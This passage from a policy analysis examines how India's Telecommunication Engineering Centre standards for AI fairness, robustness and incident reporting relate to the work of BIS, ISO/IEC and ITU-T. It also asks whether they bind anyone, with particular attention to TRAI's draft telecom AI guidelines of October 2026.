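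TEC's standard adds a risk rating, thresholds and an overall score. An auditor needs something like this to reach a verdict, and TR 24027 has no equivalent rating. Because the score depends so much on the choice of metrics, the auditor should also report each metric separately.

There is also a case for a telecom body working on bias. Agarwal and colleagues warn that AI in 6G networks could allocate resources unfairly according to location, type of device, or the make and model of network equipment. A general committee might not think to compare the service received by customers with cheap and expensive phones.

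TEC issued its fairness standard in 2023, before BIS adopted TR 24027, the report on bias. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Documents Under Development*, an undated list, still has TR 24027 as a draft when BIS was already preparing to publish 42001. LITD 30 decided to finalise 42001 only in May 2024, according to the Bureau's record of that meeting, so the list dates from then or later. TEC's standard therefore filled a gap in India's standards rather than duplicating an existing one.

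TS 12791, which Dasgupta commented on, may be a more useful complement to TEC's standard. It covers how to treat unwanted bias in classification (predicting a category) and regression (predicting a number), and TEC's method covers the same kinds of task. An operator could measure bias with TEC's standard and use TS 12791 to reduce it.

### Where the work on robustness overlaps

BIS has adopted two parts of ISO/IEC 24029, on assessing the robustness of neural networks, the type of model behind most modern AI. Part 1 is an overview, and Part 2 covers formal methods, which use mathematical proof. For example, if a neural network predicts whether a telephone switch is about to fail, an engineer might prove that no change of less than one degree in the temperature reading could alter the prediction. Testing covers only the readings that the tester tries, so a proof gives much stronger assurance,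 but proofs become harder as networks grow.

TEC's proposal covers AI in general rather than neural networks alone, but only where telecom or other digital infrastructure uses it (Suraksha P, 2024, *MeitY, DoT at work on projects for fair AI development*). Writing a competing test for neural networks would waste effort, since TEC could use the formal methods in 24029 as one of its tests and add the thresholds and the rating.

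A bigger overlap is with an Indian proposal to SC 42. In October 2024 SC 42 agreed to hold a ballot on "Reliability assessment of AI systems", which India had proposed through LITD 30. C. Anantaram, the expert presenting the proposal, told LITD 30 that it aimed to provide methods for evaluating the reliability of an AI system. Within weeks of SC 42's decision, TEC was inviting comments on its robustness plan.

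Reliability, meaning consistent performance as intended, differs slightly from robustness, but tests for the two would overlap a lot. India could therefore end up promoting one testing method abroad and another at home, and a company that sells AI to telecom operators might have to run both.

### Coordination between BIS and TEC

Neither TEC nor DoT has a seat on LITD 30, the Bureau of Indian Standards' committee on artificial intelligence. The committee's membership list, *LITD 30-Artificial Intelligence Sectional Committee*, names Kavita Bhatia of MeitY as chair and includes members from NITI Aayog, NASSCOM, universities and technology companies. An earlier list with the same title covers the committee's working groups up to September 2024. TEC was in none of these groups, although a telecom equipment manufacturers' association was in the one on foundational standards.

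This is odd because the 2025 Guidelines give BIS and TEC the same functions in AI. TEC does take part in BIS's work on other subjects. A BIS list for a different committee includes B.K. Singh of TEC. There are also informal links on AI. Balaraman Ravindran is an alternate member of LITD 30, and he and Agarwal were on the membership list of MeitY's drafting committee. But personal contacts are a fragile way to prevent duplicate standards because they can disappear when someone changes jobs.

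The overlap between TEC's and BIS's work could grow. When India hosted SC 42's plenary meeting in 2025, BIS's director general, Pramod Kumar Tiwari, announced sector-specific groups for developing AI standards and stressed collaboration with ministries and regulators, according to Construction World's *India Hosts ISO-IEC Meet, Pushes for Global AI Standards Leadership*. It is unconfirmed whether any of these groups covers telecom, but if one does, BIS will be working directly in TEC's field. Giving TEC a seat on LITD 30's working group on trustworthiness would be an easy way to start coordinating.

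### How a proposal becomes an ITU-T Recommendation

ITU-T's study groups develop its standards, which it calls Recommendations. A member proposes a new "work item" to a study group, with a justification. If the group accepts it, ITU adds the item to the work programme, and editors develop the text using further contributions from members.

ITU-T can approve a finished draft in two ways. For most technical subjects, it uses the Alternative Approval Process (AAP). The study group or one of its working parties "consents" to the draft, which sends it to a Last Call for comments. If nobody raises a serious objection, the draft becomes a Recommendation.

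The Traditional Approval Process (TAP) is slower and suits texts that affect policy or regulation. The study group "determines" that the draft is ready, ITU consults member states, and the group decides at a later meeting. ITU reported that a study group did not approve a draft called Q.5057 in July 2026 after such a consultation. Countries can also ask to move a draft from AAP to TAP. ITU's *UIT-T SG21 TD-PLEN (2026-07-06)* (2026) lists such a request from the United Kingdom and the United States for a draft about a platform for running virtual power plants.

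### India's incident schema at ITU-T

The Indian proposal with the clearest progress is J.AIID-IBC, a planned schema and taxonomy for recording AI incidents in cable networks. DoT submitted the proposal and a first draft of the text on 22 September 2025, according to ITU's *Proposal for a new work item* (2025). TEC had published the draft of its own incident standard, with a very similar title, three months earlier.

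DoT sent the proposal to Study Group 21 (SG21), which handles multimedia and cable television. This may explain why the ITU-T version covers only cable networks, while TEC's covers telecom and critical digital infrastructure. Agarwal is also one of SG21's vice-chairs.

ITU registered the work item *Schema and Taxonomy for AI Incident Databases in Integrated Broadband Cable Networks* on 18 November 2025. It lists three editors, Agarwal, Feng Ouyang and R R Yadava, and a target date of July 2026 under AAP. The field for supporting members is blank.

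The planned schema would be machine-readable, so companies' software could exchange incident records automatically. It would cover poor service quality, wrongly personalised services, bias, gaps in accessibility and weaknesses in the systems that control who can watch a channel. This coverage improves on the outage-based severity scale in Agarwal and Nene's paper. For example, if automatic captions failed for a month, deaf viewers would lose access to programmes even though the network never went down.

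DoT proposed revisions on 20 June 2026, in time for SG21's meeting from 6 to 17 July (ITU, 2026). ITU (2026) does not list the draft among the texts that SG21 consented to, determined or approved at that meeting, or among the work items it dropped, so the draft missed its target and remained a draft after the meeting.

The next opportunity is in December 2026. SG21's working party on cable and broadband is due to meet from 14 to 17 December, and the full group from 19 to 30 April 2027, according to ITU's *SG21*. The working party can consent to a draft without waiting for the full group. It met for this purpose in March, ITU (2026) reported.

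### The other proposals, and the claim that India leads

India has made at least three other AI proposals to ITU-T. ITU's *Proposed A.13 justification for initiating a new work item* (2023) concerns policy requirements for trustworthy AI in telecom. India submitted it under the procedure for documents such as technical reports, so it would not have produced a Recommendation even if it had succeeded. ITU's *Proposal to initiate a new work item on draft Recommendation Y.-Benchframe-GenAI* (2025) concerns a framework for comparing generative AI systems in telecom networks. The most recent, which ITU (2026) lists, is for security guidelines on checking where an AI model came from, whether anyone has tampered with it and whether it works as it should.

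| Subject | Proposed | Sent to | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy AI policy | August 2023 | Asia and Oceania group of SG3 (economics and policy) | Unconfirmed |
| Benchmarking generative AI | February 2025 | SG13 (future networks) | Unconfirmed |
| AI incident databases for cable networks | September 2025 | SG21 (multimedia and cable) | Accepted as a work item; still a draft after July 2026 |
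| AI model verification | August 2026 | SG17 (security) | Unconfirmed |

ITU-T is not known to have adopted any of the four. This makes it hard to accept the claim by Niraj Verma, an additional secretary at DoT, that India is leading in drafting global standards for responsible and trustworthy AI. Verma cited TEC's fairness standard, but that is a national standard, which other countries have no particular reason to follow.

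India's record at SC 42 is better, though this is the work of BIS's committee and its experts rather than TEC. Two Indian proposals, both with Indian project editors, have become the international standards ISO/IEC 24668, on managing big data analytics, and ISO/IEC 5339, on AI applications. By October 2024, Indian editors were also leading work on verifying AI systems and on benchmarking their quality, and SC 42 had agreed to hold ballots on three more Indian proposals, including the one on reliability. The two published standards are a modest share of SC 42's output, which its chair put at 35 standards in 2025.

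India Education Diary's *India Takes Global Lead in Standards Development* reported in October 2024 that India had leadership posts in all ten ITU-T study groups. These posts give India influence over how the groups run, but they don't guarantee that its drafts succeed. In SG21, Agarwal is one of several vice-chairs, and the chair is Noah Luo of the Chinese company Huawei. In July 2026 the group consented to 46 texts and started 63 new work items, while India's incident schema stayed in draft. India contributes actively and leads some projects, but on this evidence it does not lead the field.

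In July 2026, DoT signed an agreement with the Telecommunications Standards Development Society, India (TSDSI), an industry standards body, to help pay for more Indians to take part in standard-setting. DoT will cover up to 98% of TSDSI membership fees for eligible startups and small firms, and up to 80% of their travel costs for international meetings, according to the Press Information Bureau's *Department of Telecommunications signs MoU with Telecommunications Standards Development Society India (TSDSI)* (2026). This could help because small companies can rarely afford to send an engineer to Geneva several times a year. But the announcement mentions ITU and two other telecom-related bodies, not SC 42, so the funding may do little for India's work on general AI standards.

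## Is anyone obliged to use TEC's AI standards?

Probably no one is obliged to use TEC's AI standards. No known Indian law requires companies to test their AI against TEC's fairness standard or to record failures in the format of TEC's incident standard. The central government has notified the incident standard in the official Gazette, but the notice doesn't require anyone to use it. That could change if TRAI adopts its draft guidelines of October 2026, under which telecom operators would have to report their most serious AI incidents.

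### From a TEC document to a legal duty

Section 19 of the Telecommunications Act, 2023 lets the central government notify standards, and the Telecommunication (Framework to Notify Standards, Conformity Assessment and Certification) Rules, 2025 set out the procedure. The government used both in a notice dated 15 April 2026 to notify eight revised TEC standards for telecom equipment (Gazette of India, 2026). Seven are test guides for products such as servers and power plants, and none is about AI. The notice went out under TEC's own name and a deputy director general signed it, so notification does not show that anyone outside DoT has examined a standard.

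Notification also doesn't settle whether a standard is compulsory. One of the eight is a test guide for quantum random number generators, devices that use quantum physics to produce unpredictable numbers. The notice makes the guide official but doesn't require anyone to have a device tested. Another rule has to specify who must comply. It is unconfirmed whether the 2025 rules attach any such duty to a notified standard.

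Under the Mandatory Testing and Certification of Telecom Equipment (MTCTE) scheme, listed telecom products must pass tests and get a certificate. The February 2025 order on TEC's "Essential Requirements" is part of this scheme. The tests focus on electromagnetic interference and compatibility, safety and conventional telecom security, according to *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025). They don't cover fairness.

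The government notified the incident standard separately, later in April 2026. That standard would be a poor fit for MTCTE because a laboratory that tests equipment such as routers can't test whether a company will complete a form after an incident. The fairness standard is not among the eight in the earlier notice, and it is unconfirmed whether the government has notified it at another time.

### The case for starting with voluntary measures

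The *India AI Governance Guidelines* recommend voluntary measures first, with incentives for companies to adopt them, and allow for some to become binding later. They also say that weak trust and safety measures could slow the adoption of AI.

TEC's own work is a good argument for this order. An assessor can change the Fairness Score just by adding a metric, as the complaints example showed. If a law had required a score of 0.9 in 2023, companies would now be choosing their metrics to reach it, and TEC would find it harder to correct the method because businesses would have built their compliance around it. TEC can fix such problems easily while the standard is voluntary.

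The obvious objection is that nobody can enforce a voluntary standard. A company that gets a bad Fairness Score can keep quiet about it, so the published scores will mostly be good ones. Agarwal and Nene reviewed the existing public incident databases and found that companies also under-report incidents because they have no obligation to disclose them. The databases rely heavily on a small group of contributors and a few Western newspapers, which are unlikely to notice a fault inside an Indian operator's network.

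Competition makes this worse. If only one operator reports its AI failures, its rivals learn from them without disclosing their own, and its customers may conclude that it has the worst network. Even an operator willing to share therefore has a reason to wait for the others. A duty that applies to all operators removes that disadvantage, which goodwill and a well-designed form can't do.

Incentives could help a little. Agarwal and Nene suggest protecting companies from liability when they report in good faith, giving them credit with the regulator for managing risks early, and letting them see anonymised data from the whole industry. Access to this data would work best as an incentive if it were limited to companies that contribute.

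The two finished standards can therefore be treated differently. The case for making operators report serious incidents now is strong, because a report is useful even if the categories are imperfect. A compulsory pass mark for fairness should wait until TEC has decided which metrics count.

### What existing law misses

Agarwal and Nene argue that Indian law requires companies to report cyberattacks and data breaches, but not AI failures that are neither. Both work in government, Agarwal at DoT and Nene at an institute under the Ministry of Defence. They are well placed to know the rules, but they are also arguing for a reporting duty that would put TEC's incident standard to use.

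They examined three groups of laws:

| Law | What triggers a report | An AI failure it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Information Technology Act, 2000, and the 2013 rules on CERT-In, India's computer emergency response team | Security incidents such as unauthorised access or denial of service | Service that stays up but is consistently worse for one group |
| Telecommunications Act, 2023, and two sets of 2024 rules | An event that puts telecom cyber security at risk, which operators must report within six hours | A model that slowly loses accuracy as conditions change ("model drift") |
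| Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023 | A breach of personal data | Traffic-management software that causes congestion |

They accept that the CERT-In rules are broad enough to cover a complete network outage caused by AI, but they are concerned about failures that don't look like security problems. For example, Airtel uses AI to detect spam. If such a system blocked thousands of small businesses' legitimate messages for a month, the operator would have nothing to report under these laws, because nobody would have attacked the network or leaked any data.

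However, the paper's legal analysis leaves out TRAI's quality-of-service regulations, which set standards for mobile and broadband service. If faulty AI made calls drop across a district, the operator might breach those standards regardless of the cause. But quality-of-service figures would not necessarily show that AI was to blame, and a good average could hide poor service to one group of customers. So the gap exists but is probably narrower than the paper suggests. Its size is unknown because, as Agarwal and Nene acknowledge, data on AI failures in Indian telecom is scarce.

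To close the gap, they propose a new legal definition of a "telecommunications AI incident". It would cover disruption of telecom functions, unauthorised access, and harm to people, property or the environment. It would also cover "the introduction of bias, vulnerabilities, or unpredictable outcomes in automated processes", with no minimum level of harm. This last part is too broad for a legal duty. One of their examples is a voice system that misunderstands a customer, which must happen many times a day in any large call centre. They would make reporting compulsory only for high-risk incidents, so the scope of the duty would depend mostly on how the government defines "high-risk".

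They also want an existing body, such as TEC or TRAI, to run the incident database, issue guidance and fine companies that don't comply. They prefer a specialised technical organisation with some government oversight to a government department, which could have conflicts of interest. TEC has the technical knowledge, but it is an attached office of DoT, and the government owns one of the operators, BSNL. TRAI's separate legal status makes it the better choice for imposing fines, though TEC could still maintain the schema.

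### Adding fairness and robustness to equipment tests

Another proposal is to extend MTCTE to AI, so that equipment containing AI would have to pass checks on fairness, robustness and security before installation. This would be the most direct way to make TEC's AI standards compulsory, because the scheme already exists and TEC writes requirements for it.

The scheme would be better suited to testing robustness than fairness. A laboratory can feed corrupted data to a network controller and see whether it fails, but fairness depends much more on where and how an operator uses the system. Equipment that allocates network capacity could treat every test user equally, then favour city customers once it has learned from an operator's traffic. The scheme would also miss software that isn't part of any equipment, such as a program that sorts complaints. The robustness standard, which would matter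 most here, may not be finished.

Agarwal and Nene propose a five-layer model of how law, standards and certification should fit together in AI governance. Each layer is more specific than the one above it. The first two columns below come from their model, and the other two show how far India has got.

| Layer | Main owner | Fairness | Incident reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Laws, regulations and policies | Governments and multilateral organisations | No known duty to test | No known duty specific to AI; TRAI's draft would add one |
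| 2. Standards | Standards organisations | TEC's fairness standard | TEC's incident standard |
| 3. Assessment procedures | Standards organisations | The three steps in TEC's fairness standard | None known |
| 4. Tools and metrics | Academia, researchers and industry | Nishpaksh, which still has faults | None known |
| 5. Certification | Developers and auditors | At an early stage in September 2025 | None known |

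The model helps show what is missing in India, where companies can look up a standard method for assessing AI fairness but no law requires them to use it. Agarwal and Nene see the opposite problem in the European Union, whose AI Act may require a fairness assessment without specifying how to do it.

Their evidence for the model is weaker. They say two case studies validate it, but these cover fairness and incident reporting, the two subjects on which Agarwal helped develop TEC's methods. A harder test would be a subject where TEC has done nothing, such as privacy. The model also has no step for checking whether a standard is any good, so the tools and certificates below layer 2 will repeat any flaw in a layer 2 formula.

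### TRAI's draft guidelines

In 2023, TRAI recommended a much broader regulatory framework that would cover all sectors and place legally binding obligations on high-risk uses of AI that directly affect people, according to Legal 500, a guide to the legal profession. An independent statutory body, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority of India, would have overseen it. TRAI's chairman later said the recommendations were with the government, Lokmat Times reported. In April 2026, MeitY created a committee of advisers and a group led by a minister, neither of which is an independent authority.

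TRAI's draft of 30 October 2026 applies only to telecom. It is meant to put the 2025 Guidelines into practice consistently in that sector, according to the official statement quoted in IANS's *TRAI releases draft guidelines on responsible use of AI in telecommunication networks* (2026). TRAI is therefore turning part of a voluntary national framework into instructions for one industry.

Business Standard's *Trai proposes AI governance framework, accountability rules for telcos* (2026) gives the fullest account of the text. Each operator would need a board-approved AI policy covering matters such as data governance, human oversight and customer complaints. It would have to classify its AI systems as high, medium or low risk based on their importance to the network, their financial and operational effects, and their potential effects on consumers. All systems would need appropriate human oversight,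 and operators would be responsible for vendors' systems as well as their own.

*TRAI proposes AI safety panels at telecom firms* (Kumar, 2026) reports that operators such as Jio, Airtel and Vodafone Idea would have to set up AI governance and safety committees. EconoTimes' *India’s TRAI Proposes AI Rules for Applicable Authorized Telecom Entities* (2026) adds that AI systems would need approval before use. It is unconfirmed who would approve them, but Business Standard lists "deployment approvals" among the subjects of the operator's own policy, which suggests that the company would approve its own systems rather than need a licence from TRAI.

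The draft classifies incidents as critical, high, moderate or low in severity. Operators would have to report critical and high-severity incidents to TRAI "in a prescribed format". TRAI had not yet specified the deadlines for these reports, according to Free Press Journal's *Human Oversight, Incident Reporting Mandatory*.

### How much of the draft comes from TEC

Whether the draft cites TEC's standards is unconfirmed, but it shows signs of TEC's influence. Its four severity levels have the same names as those in Agarwal and Nene's schema, and its three risk levels match the fairness standard's. The match in risk levels proves little on its own, because high, medium and low are common labels.

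The wording is better evidence. In the passage Business Standard quotes, TRAI warns of "unintended model behavior such as model drift, and adversarial attacks". The introduction to Agarwal and Nene's paper on incident law contains exactly the same phrase. Both texts then discuss the resilience of telecom infrastructure, "particularly in its critical components". TRAI's staff very probably drew on the paper or on another document that shares its text.

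TEC's work could become compulsory through the "prescribed format". TRAI needs a form for incident reports, and TEC has already designed one. If TRAI prescribed it, operators would have to use the incident standard to report their worst failures, even though the standard itself would still be voluntary.

TRAI should not copy the severity scale along with the form. Agarwal and Nene's scale rates a regional outage as moderate, so an AI failure that cut off a whole region's phones would fall below the reporting threshold. A year of worse service for rural customers might also fall below it, and they argue that existing law misses this kind of failure. TRAI's definitions of the four levels are unconfirmed.

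### Would it bind operators?

The draft has no legal force yet, and the final version may have little. It uses the language of a legal duty (incidents "shall be informed to TRAI"), but TRAI calls the document "guidelines". Other drafts on its consultation list, such as one on handling consumer complaints, are called "regulations", which suggests that the guidelines would be less binding. It is unconfirmed whether TRAI could penalise an operator for ignoring them.

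Operators had until 27 November 2026 to comment. TRAI then posted an extension letter, and the consultation was still open on 5 December. No operator's response to the draft is publicly known, so it is too early to say whether the industry supports or opposes it. Operators have reasons to worry about the cost. Baburajan (2026), in *TRAI Proposes AI Guidelines for Telecom Operators*, expects they might have to spend more on risk management, internal audits, cyber security and training.

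When TRAI consulted on AI in 2022, RJIL (2022), the company that runs Jio's network, suggested that TRAI delay its recommendations until an advisory body existed and had developed principles for responsible AI. India now has national principles and an expert committee on AI policy, so the argument for waiting is weaker than it was. Jio could still say that its condition hasn't quite been met, because the committee advises MeitY's group rather than sector regulators.

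Operators probably expected the draft. On 14 September 2026, TRAI's chairman, Anil Kumar Lahoti, said at an event held by COAI, the operators' association, that companies should assess AI risks, keep logs of decisions and test models before deployment. According to The Pioneer's *TRAI chief urges safeguards and oversight for telecom AI* (2026), he also warned about systems that flag legitimate customers as harmful. TEC's fairness standard could help assessors check for this, for instance by comparing how often a fraud detector wrongly flags customers in different regions.

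### Evidence that anyone uses the standards

A voluntary standard can still matter if enough companies adopt it. But there is no confirmed case of a company being certified under the fairness standard, an outside audit following it, or a public tender requiring it. No operator is confirmed to be recording its incidents in TEC's format either.

The indirect evidence suggests that use of the standards is low. Before Nishpaksh, organisations had almost no practical tools for applying the fairness standard. In February 2026 TRAI held a session on responsible AI for telecom executives and policymakers, where one might have expected an operator to mention using TEC's standards. The report by Goemkarponn, a news site in Goa, describes discussion of governance and safeguards but doesn't mention any operator using the standards.

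TRAI's draft could increase demand for TEC's standards even if it never mentions TEC. An operator that is responsible for a vendor's AI will want proof that the AI works properly, and a TEC fairness report could be one form of proof. The operator could require the report in its contract, which would bind the vendor without any new law.

The government could do the same as a buyer. If BSNL asked for a TEC fairness report in its next tender for customer-service software, every bidder would have to produce one. The tender would need to name the metrics and the groups to compare, or each bidder would choose the ones that gave it the best score.
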